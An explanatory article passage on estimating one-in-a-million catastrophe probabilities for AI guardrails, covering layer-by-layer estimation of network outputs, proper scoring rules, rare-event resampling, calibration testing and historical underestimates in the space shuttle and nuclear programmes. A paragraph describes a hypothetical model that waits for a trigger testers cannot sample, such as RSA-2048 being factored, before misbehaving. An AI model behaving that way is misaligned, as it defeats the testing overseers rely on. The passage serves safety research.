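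*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) achieves this for a special case, untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer of these networks takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. The algorithm starts with the means and covariances of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. It also tracks higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. It calculates the effect of the weighted sums on all these quantities exactly and approximates the effect of the fixed function with a truncated series.

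For networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the algorithm can provably reach a sufficiently small target error faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

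To test rare events, they made the last layer output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. With the computation needed for 5,695 plain samples, the algorithm's relative error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities down to about 1.8 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that, roughly 1,100 times the computation. The algorithm still beat every alternative they tried at probabilities near two in 100 million. They calculated these errors over groups of networks whose probabilities spanned a factor of ten, so the larger probabilities in each group count for more.

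This is the relative accuracy that a one-in-a-million threshold requires, but random networks are a favourable case because their activity stays close to a normal distribution when the layers are wide. Training gives a network structure, which can create the dependencies that the approximation leaves out. Wu and colleagues list trained, very deep and very narrow networks as key open challenges.

The Center's own 2024 account of the approach gives an example of how such dependencies can make an estimate badly wrong. One layer computes a complicated bit from the input, and the next layer computes the same bit again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first bit was computed, so it treats the two bits as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree with probability one half. If the network made twenty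 such checks on different bits and caused a catastrophe when all of them passed, the method would estimate the probability of catastrophe as 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though the catastrophe is certain.

Critics, including a former researcher at the Center, doubt that the general problem can be solved. One example is estimating the chance that a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, writes a reply of at least a hundred words that ends with a particular threat. An enormous number of replies could end that way, each very unlikely, and nobody has suggested how to add up their probabilities from the network's weights. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

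The network may not contain all the information needed to estimate a rare event's probability. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt has three unusual properties at once. Multiplying their separate frequencies could give an answer that is far too low, as with the twenty features that a common cause switched on together. Here, only the prompts themselves can show whether the properties tend to occur together. The Center answers that an estimate needs to account only for what the model knows, because a model can't plan around a correlation it doesn't know about. The critics reply that nobody has explained precisely what it means for a model to know something in this sense. The Center's answer also doesn't cover accidental failures, which a model can cause without knowing how likely they are.

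A model waiting for an opportunity could also choose a signal that testers cannot include in their distribution. It might wait until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Random guessing would produce the right factors with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate over the testers' distribution would be negligible, although the signal might be almost certain to arrive eventually. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its current methods would miss such a model. It hopes to build whatever the model has worked out about its future inputs into the estimate, but has not yet found a way.

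## Can training and testing be changed so that relative error counts?

Developers can make relative error count by changing the loss, the mix of training examples or the test. The mathematics of all three is well understood, but each needs examples in which harm occurred, and there are almost none for catastrophes.

### Every scoring rule weights a range of thresholds

A scoring rule assigns a loss to an estimate q once the outcome is known. It is proper if the average loss is lowest when q equals the true probability p. Log loss and the Brier score are proper, but the absolute difference between q and the outcome is not. If p is below one half, the average of that difference is lowest at q = 0, so a network trained on it would learn to assign every catastrophe a probability of zero.

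Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, set out a result that goes back to the 1960s. Every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a weight function w(c), which gives a weight of zero or more to each probability level c between 0 and 1. The excess loss is

∫ |c − p| w(c) dc,

taken over the levels between p and q.

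Each level c can be read as the threshold at which a guardrail refuses. If c lies between the estimate and the truth, the guardrail's decision is wrong and adds |c − p| to the average loss, as derived earlier, with the loss from a catastrophe set to 1. If c lies anywhere else, the decision is right and adds no loss. A proper scoring rule therefore sums these added losses over many guardrails with different thresholds, each weighted by w(c).

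Squared error weights all thresholds c equally, so only a millionth of its total weight lies below 10⁻⁶. Log loss has weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which at small c gives every tenfold range of thresholds the same total weight. The Itakura–Saito loss has weight 1/c², which gives each tenfold range ten times the weight of the range above it. Wu and Hilton used this loss to compare estimators because it depends only on the ratio p/q. In general, a weight of c^(−α) makes the excess loss from a given relative error proportional to p^(2−α). The excess loss is therefore proportional to p² for squared error and to p for log loss, as the small-p expansion showed, and does not depend on p for Itakura–Saito.

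The table gives the excess loss from a tenfold error at p = 10⁻⁶. It includes the loss implicit in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers.

| Loss | Weight at small c, up to a constant | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Log loss | 1/c | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boosting loss | 1/c^1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
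| Itakura–Saito | 1/c² | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant changes nothing important, so the useful comparisons are within a row or between values of p. Only boosting loss assigns the two errors the same value. At p = 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁶, the loss from the same errors would be a million times as large under squared error, a thousand times as large under log loss, 32 times as large under boosting loss and the same under Itakura–Saito.

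Buja and colleagues suggest concentrating the loss's weight in a smooth peak around the guardrail's single threshold, which they call tailoring. Putting all the weight exactly at the threshold would make the loss equal the guardrail's own expected loss from wrong decisions, but it would stay flat until an estimate crossed the threshold, so gradient-based training would have no gradient to use. If the peak has a mean of 10⁻⁶ and a standard deviation of 7 × 10⁻⁷, mistaking a risk of 0.5 for 0.01 adds practically nothing to the loss, while mistaking 10⁻³ for 10⁻⁷ adds about 980 times the action's benefit. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help rigid models, such as linear ones, much more than flexible ones. A rigid model can't fit every probability level at once and has to fit some less accurately, whereas a flexible model with enough data can fit them all under any proper loss.

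### A loss that stays finite at zero

Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, which is why Wu and Hilton had to adjust their estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the need for a curve by changing the loss. They use the weight

w(c) = (c + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a very small positive number. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is Itakura–Saito loss. With ε above zero, the weight can't exceed ε^(−α), so the integral from zero to p is finite. To put events of different rarity on the same scale, they multiply each excess loss by p^(α−2).

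The choice of ε determines how heavily an estimate of zero is penalized. In Parulekar and Liu's main comparison, with α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-a-million event is about 1,065, compared with 3.0 for a tenfold error. With α = 2 and the smaller ε they use for that setting, the penalty for zero is about three million. The scores of methods that often return zero therefore depend heavily on the experimenters' choice of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, those scores changed a great deal, but the result of their main comparison, between two methods that avoid zeros, held almost throughout.

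The exponent α controls the asymmetry. With ε = 0 and the rescaling, underestimating by a factor m costs

∫ (u − 1) u^(α−3) du,

with u running from 1 to m, and overestimating by the same factor costs

∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du.

The two are equal when α − 3 = −α, which gives α = 1.5. This is also the exponent of boosting loss at small probabilities. The loss from a tenfold underestimate is 4.8 times the loss from a tenfold overestimate at α = 2, 100 times at α = 3 and about 350,000 times at α = 6. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. They also allow a rarity premium, γ, which multiplies an event's weight by 10^γ for each tenfold drop in its probability.

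All these versions are proper, so an estimator that knew p could not improve its expected score by reporting a different number. The squared error of the logarithm, another common measure, lacks this property when the estimator is unsure of p. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷, its average is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the answer that minimizes the expected squared log error is 10⁻⁶, which is five times too low.

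### A ranking that depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu used the new loss to test a new estimator on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, in which the event is a small transformer ranking a given token first. The estimator applies multilevel splitting to the network's internal activity instead of its input text. It works as follows:

1. Record the activity of the last layer on 65,536 random inputs, and rescale it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread.
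2. Describe the rescaled activity with a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student-t with five degrees of freedom for each coordinate independently.
3. Start with 2,000 recorded activity patterns, and score each by how far the target token leads or trails the best other token.
4. Keep the top 40 percent, copy them until there are 2,000 again, and move each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps follow the fitted distribution and never fall below the current cut-off score.
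5. Repeat until the target token ranks first, and multiply the surviving fractions.

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 rounds. Activity, unlike text, can change by small amounts, so working with it avoids the search through text that often ends in an estimate of zero.

The table shows losses averaged over eight input distributions for models with one, two and four layers. The loss in the first three columns of figures penalises underestimates and overestimates equally (α = 1.5), while the loss in the last three penalises underestimates more (α = 2).

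| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers | 4 layers | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

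Under the symmetric loss, splitting does best on two models and roughly ties for best on the third. Under the asymmetric loss, recombining activations does best on all three because it tends to overestimate. The same reversal appears between squared log error and ordinary Itakura–Saito loss, so it isn't peculiar to the new loss. Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, comes last here because its estimates of zero are left unadjusted. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

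For a guardrail, the sizes of these losses matter more than the ranking. An average loss of 17.3 at α = 1.5 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. A few very bad estimates account for much of that average, but the errors vary widely anyway. Depending on the model and the input distribution, the standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 for splitting, and from 4 to about 60 for recombined activations. Repeated runs on the same token agreed closely, so repetition would not have exposed the errors.

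Splitting also has its clearest advantage on events much rarer than one in a million. The benchmark's reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, with a standard error of 48 percent at 10⁻⁹. When Parulekar and Liu grouped the tokens by how often they occurred in the reference runs, splitting did better for the rarer groups on every model. For tokens with at least 2,000 occurrences (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), recombining activations did much better on the two larger models, with losses of 14.9 and 9.9, compared with 89.2 and 30.7 for splitting. Recombining activations is also 300 to 400 times faster than splitting.

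### Training on more harmful cases

Suppose a developer has records of ten billion actions, of which 10,000 led to harm. Training on all of them is slow, and nearly all are harmless. The developer can keep every harmful case and a random sample of one in 10,000 harmless ones. That leaves about a million harmless cases, so roughly 1 percent of the training set is harmful.

For any type of action, this leaves the number of harmful cases unchanged and divides the number of harmless ones by 10,000, so the odds of harm rise by a factor of 10,000. To undo this, the developer adds the logarithm of the fraction kept to the fitted log-odds:

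corrected log-odds = fitted log-odds + ln(1/10,000) = fitted log-odds − 9.21.

If the network outputs 1 percent, its odds are 0.0101, the corrected odds are 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and the corrected probability is almost exactly one in a million.

The correction turns additive accuracy into relative accuracy. An estimate with an additive error of 0.001 is useless when the true probability is 10⁻⁶. But if the same error on the resampled data puts the network's answer between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, the corrected probability is between 0.91 and 1.11 in a million.

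King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science, where the rare event was war. Their data covered 303,814 pairings of countries in particular years, of which 1,042 were at war. They advise collecting every war and no more than about two to five times as many cases of peace, which can save 99 percent of the cost of gathering new variables. Additional harmless cases would add little precision. In the simplest case, where every action has the same risk, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, for n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless cases. The standard error is therefore 41 percent larger with equal numbers than with unlimited harmless cases, but only 10 percent larger with five times as many harmless cases as harmful ones.

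*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proved the general version for logistic regression, a standard model in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. As the data grow, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmful cases, however many harmless cases there are. Copying the harmful cases to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates worse. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extended the proof to nonlinear models, including neural networks, and applied the correction to more than 300 billion records of whether people clicked.

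Both proofs assume that inputs change the odds only by limited factors, so that no input makes the rare event likely. Wang gives the example of phoning while driving, which raises the chance of an accident without making one probable. The assumption doesn't hold for a guardrail, because some of the actions it must evaluate are nearly certain to cause harm.

The method also helps little when harmful cases are almost absent, and when there are none, it has no events to keep. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) reports a simulated data set with two events in a million records. The standard fitting procedure found no solution in 110 of 1,000 random redraws of the full data set.

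Developers could write or simulate catastrophes instead, but to correct the model's estimates they would then have to estimate the true rate of harm. The correction in the example works because the developer knows what fraction of the harmless cases was kept. If developers guess a rate of harm that is ten times too low, every small estimate will also be ten times too low.

A network trained on synthetic cases can also learn the wrong distinction. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The two groups differ in whether they sought medical care as well as in whether they have cancer, so the model partly learns who goes to hospital. A network that compares invented catastrophes with ordinary activity logs could likewise learn to recognise invented text. It would then give a very low estimate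 for a real catastrophe written up like an ordinary log entry. King and Zeng's remedy is to draw the comparison group from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy. Here, that would mean using harmless scenarios produced by the same process as the catastrophes. This would remove the difference in style, but real catastrophes might still not look like the invented ones.

### Weighting the loss

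A developer can also keep the data as they are and give harm queries more weight in the loss. If one query in 10,000 is about harm, giving each of them a weight of 10,000 gives them about half the total weight. In principle, the best answer is still the true probability p, because the weight depends on the question and not on the outcome. But the penalty for a large relative error is still too small. If the predictor gives 10⁻⁶ on every harm query when the truth is 10⁻⁵, the weighted average excess loss is only about 7 × 10⁻⁶ nats, because the expected log-loss penalty for a given relative error shrinks in proportion to p.

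A tail-weighted loss, such as Itakura–Saito loss, removes that factor. Ignoring constants, a network trained with it would incur a loss of ln q when no harm follows and 1/q + ln q when harm follows. The slope with respect to ln q is 1 in the first case and 1 − 1/q in the second, which averages 1 − p/q. On average, training would then correct the estimate in proportion to its relative error, whereas under log loss the correction is proportional to the additive error.

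The new loss is difficult to train with because, at an estimate of q = 10⁻⁶, a single harmful outcome pushes the estimate up about a million times as hard as a harmless one pushes it down. The slope of the loss is also as noisy as before relative to its mean, with a standard deviation still about 350 times the mean for a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The new loss changes the weight of rare events relative to common ones, but it adds no information about the rare ones.

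Developers often cap the influence of any single example to keep training stable, but here a cap could drive the estimate towards zero. Suppose p is one in a million and the cap is 1,000. Out of a million queries, 999,999 push the estimate down by 1 each and one pushes it up by 1,000, so the estimate keeps falling. Training without any harmful examples has the same result, since ln q falls without limit as q shrinks. Buja and colleagues show that a loss avoids this unlimited fall only if its weight grows more slowly than 1/c² near zero. Itakura–Saito just fails this condition, and they knew of no proposed scoring rule that failed it. Adding Parulekar and Liu's ε to the weight would stop the loss from falling without limit, but they use their loss only to score finished estimates, and their rescaling by p^(α−2) requires the true probability.

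Weights can also make training unstable when the data are resampled. Instead of correcting the log-odds, a developer can give each harmless case that was kept a weight of 10,000, to stand for those that were dropped. Wang and colleagues consider a version in which some harmless cases are more likely to be kept than others. A case that had a tiny chance of being kept then gets an enormous weight and can dominate the fit. Correcting the log-odds avoids this because it uses only the logarithm of that chance. Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is at least as precise as weighting, assuming the model has the right form. King and Zeng nevertheless prefer weighting in most cases where the true rate is known, because it is more robust if the model has the wrong form. For a network trained on very few harmful examples, instability seems a more pressing danger than the wrong form.

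The Alignment Research Center warned that a KL objective may ignore a "lethality" feature that matters only for catastrophes. It left that problem open, and the scoring rules above don't solve it because they apply to a single yes-or-no question with known outcomes. The Center needs a loss for a model of a network's whole internal activity, and giving extra weight to the activity that leads to catastrophe requires knowing which activity that is.

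### Testing calibration at one in a million

A predictor is calibrated if events that it estimates at probability q happen a fraction q of the time. A tester learns almost nothing from one action with an estimate of 10⁻⁶, since anyone would have expected a harmless outcome. Testers therefore have to group forecasts and compare the number of harms in each group with the sum of its estimates.

The forecasts can cover different kinds of events. Ten million different actions, each with an estimated probability of harm near 10⁻⁶, should produce about ten harms. If exactly ten occur, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the estimates are right on average to within about a factor of two. A group of 100,000 is far too small, because it would contain no harm 90 percent of the time if the estimates were right and 37 percent of the time if they were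 ten times too low. Errors within a group can cancel, so testers also need to split the forecasts by type of action, with ten million forecasts in each subgroup.

Seismologists group forecasts in a similar way. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes forecasts that divide a region into bins of space, time and magnitude, each with a small probability of containing an earthquake. It treats the Brier score and log loss as good candidates for evaluating them. If 10,000 bins each have a one-in-a-thousand probability, about ten should contain an earthquake. If the probability were one in a million, it would take 10 million bins to expect the same number.

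Scoring forecasts only on the cases where disaster struck saves effort, but it rewards overestimates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose one forecaster always answers 50 percent and another correctly answers one in a million. On the cases where harm occurred, the first has a log loss of 0.69 nats and the second 13.8, so the first scores better. Similarly, a guardrail tested only on past accidents would score best if it refused everything.

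Meteorologists and others who verify forecasts of extremes avoid this by weighting the thresholds they ask about instead of the outcomes. For a quantity such as temperature or the cost of damage, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it exceed z?". *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) recommends a version of this score that puts more weight on high values of z, for forecasts that give a full probability distribution. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) extends this weighting to calibration checks and applies it to forecasts of extreme heat.

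For a guardrail, these tools would focus a test on severe harms while keeping it proper. But the weighted score is still built from Brier scores, so its excess at each threshold is the square of an additive error. Emphasising severe harms therefore doesn't by itself make the score sensitive to whether their probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵.

The other way to reduce the number of cases is to test on proxy events, which are related to the catastrophe but more common. Suppose one action in a thousand causes a near miss and one near miss in a thousand becomes a catastrophe. About 10,000 actions would produce ten near misses, enough to check an estimate of the first rate. Checking an estimate of the second would take about 10,000 near misses, and therefore ten million actions, unless testers could stage near misses in a simulator. Neither check would cover actions that cause a catastrophe without a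 near miss.

Parulekar and Liu tuned their estimator on proxy tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure, and then used it on tokens as rare as 10⁻⁹. The tuning correctly led them to choose a heavy-tailed distribution over a normal one. On twelve rare tokens from the hardest set of inputs, the normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for eleven, and the chosen distribution did so for one. A distribution with even heavier tails, which the tuning had not selected, did so for none.

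## How accurate have real estimates of tiny probabilities been?

Lottery operators estimate tiny probabilities very accurately. In a game where players choose six numbers from 49, each ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot, and an operator that sells hundreds of millions of tickets finds about as many jackpot winners as those odds imply. The operator knows exactly how the draw works and can check the odds against a long record. People who estimate the chance of a disaster usually have neither advantage. Where later accidents have made it possible to check their estimates, most have been too low, by factors ranging from less than two to more than a thousand.

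### The space shuttle

Before the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

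NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The managers' estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 1,500, and the engineers' by a factor of 1.5. Because two losses are a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Even if the true rate was 1 in 560, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 180. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been just under one in a million.

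The average loss rate over all the flights makes the engineers' estimate look more accurate than it was for the early flights, because NASA made the shuttle safer as it learned from experience. According to a news report copied on collectSPACE, a spaceflight history site, NASA's safety office later reviewed the programme and estimated the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By those figures, the engineers were wrong by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of 10,000. The figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. Only one shuttle was lost, but if they are right, the chance of losing one or none was about one in four.

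Feynman preferred to start from the record of similar machines. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets flown, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk to between 1 in 25 and 1 in 50 per flight. A booster destroyed one shuttle in 135 flights, so this estimate was three to five times the observed rate, a difference that chance could easily produce. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets carried no crew. With a crew aboard, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

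Managers also counted each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. A ring had failed in a test when cut three times as deep as this erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. By the rule of three, the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last showed only that the risk of a loss was below about 1 in 8.

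Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied even more. Management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses, but 135 flights are too few to show which estimate was right. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 100 per flight, there would still have been a 26 percent chance of no loss from this cause.

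### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that would melt a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. Raju (2014) recounts in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that General Electric argued in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three 1/100 chances together is right only if the subsystems fail independently. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan at once. If each generator had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

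In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) checked the first large assessment, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years and had four core melts, counting the three at Fukushima as one. The observed rate was therefore 1 in 3,700, with a 95 percent interval from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 5.4, with a range of 1.5 to 14.

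If the 1975 figure had been right for every reactor, the probability of four or more melts would have been 0.7 percent. But the study covered American reactors, and only one of the four accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979, happened in the United States. One melt in 3,731 American reactor-years gives the same factor of 5.4, but even if the study's figure had been exactly right, the chance of at least one melt in that many reactor-years would have been about 17 percent.

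The gap is wider for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, took the most pessimistic typical predictions, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large release. Over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, these imply about one core-damage event, when three to five were observed, and about 0.1 large releases, when two to four were observed. The second prediction was too low by a factor of 20 to 40. Sornette and his co-authors warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. Counting Fukushima once gives three core-damage events and two large releases. If the predictions were right, 15,000 reactor-years would have a 19 percent chance of producing at least three core-damage events, but only a 1 percent chance of producing at least two large releases.

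Raju finds much larger discrepancies using the manufacturers' figures for three reactor designs, which range from 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. He counts eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years, a rate 740 to 5,200 times as high as those figures. He argues that no reasonable improvement in safety over time could explain the gap. However, the manufacturers' figures are for newer designs than the reactors that failed, so the record can't show how dangerous the new designs are. It is still good evidence against the method that produced such figures.

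The main dispute among statisticians is also about how far past accidents apply to present reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared several models with an American industry estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012). Treating all reactors since the 1950s as equally safe gives a rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 33 times the industry's estimate. Assuming that the rate falls steadily over time gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for 2011, only 1.6 times the estimate. Their preferred model, which gives recent accidents more weight than old ones, gives 1.95 × 10⁻³ for 2011, nearly 100 times the estimate, compared with only 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ for 2010.

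In the second model, risk falls steadily by about 11 percent a year, which would have made reactors 18 times safer between 1986 and 2011. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) cast doubt on this in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes and found that the rate of those costing more than $20 million fell until about the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, then roughly levelled off. The preferred model has the opposite weakness, since a single accident raised its estimate 44-fold. More recently, Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts in more than 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

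Wheatley and his co-authors report another defence, made by specialists in risk assessment, that it is unfair to compare most assessments with all accidents. Most assessments cover only part of the risk, often just failures that begin inside the plant during normal operation. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95 percent of the risk to outside causes. If that share applied to core melts, an assessment limited to inside causes would be 20 times too low even if every calculation were right. This limited scope explains much of the gap, but anyone who used the result as the total risk still underestimated it.

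Assessments of outside causes can be badly wrong too. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, reports that Japanese modellers put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the Fukushima site below 2 × 10⁻⁵. Historians have found six such earthquakes on that coast since 869. That is about 5 × 10⁻³ a year, at least 250 times the estimate. Lévêque adds that engineers use these assessments mainly to find a plant's weakest points. An assessment that underestimates every risk tenfold can still rank the risks correctly, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold also depends on their size.

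| Event | Estimate | Record | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle loss, managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | 1,500 |
| Shuttle loss, engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 | 1.5 |
| Core melt, 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 4 in 14,766 | 5.4 |
| Core melt, US industry | 1 in 50,000 reactor-years | Depends on the model | 1.6 to 98 |
| Large release | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 2 to 4 in 10,000–15,000 | 20 to 40 |
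| Magnitude 8 earthquake, Fukushima | Below 1 in 50,000 years | 6 in about 1,140 | At least 250 |

These cases are not a fair sample of all estimates, because people seldom go back to check a small probability unless the disaster has happened. An industry that estimated its risks correctly and had no accident wouldn't appear in the table.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

An analyst's figure is the probability of disaster on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when the figure is tiny, the chance of a flaw in the analysis can matter far more than the figure itself. If q is the analyst's estimate, s the chance that the analysis is unsound and h the probability of harm if it is, the total probability is

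(1 − s)q + sh.

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and harm then has a probability of one in a thousand. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, just as a theory with a weight of 0.001 supplied nearly all the risk in the earlier two-theory example.

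A smaller estimate from the analyst barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster caused by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula lowers the total from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

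There is some evidence about s. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, despite strong reasons to be careful. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on one hypothetical risk. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one.

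The value of h is much harder to defend, and Ord and his co-authors concede that we have very little idea what it should be for a collider. With s at one in a thousand, setting h to 0.1 gives a total of 10⁻⁴, while setting it to 10⁻⁶ gives 2 × 10⁻⁹. The formula therefore doesn't produce an estimate, and the total of one in a million in the worked example is only an illustration. A critic can go further and say that the argument proves nothing, since the answer depends on an invented number.

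But anyone who acts on the report's 10⁻⁹ is also assuming a value for h. The total stays within a factor of two of 10⁻⁹ only if h is no more than about one in a million, and it stays below a one-in-a-million threshold only if h is below one in a thousand. Both are substantial claims about what would happen if the experts were wrong, and each needs its own justification.

Sometimes there are good reasons to think h is small. If people have taken a billion similar actions without harm, the rule of three puts h below about 3 × 10⁻⁹, whatever the analysis got wrong. Ord and his co-authors consider the worry that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. Neither argument applies to a new type of action with a known mechanism for harm.

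s and h also have to refer to the same flaws. Many errors don't overturn the conclusion, so if s is taken from the rate of all errors, h should be low. For example, after the American collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the flaw and got a new limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² a year, which was lower than the old one.

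Ord and his co-authors expect errors to raise very low estimates more often than they lower them, since nearly any other value of the probability would be higher. They even apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and the report's 10⁻⁹ is right, the average of the two answers is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

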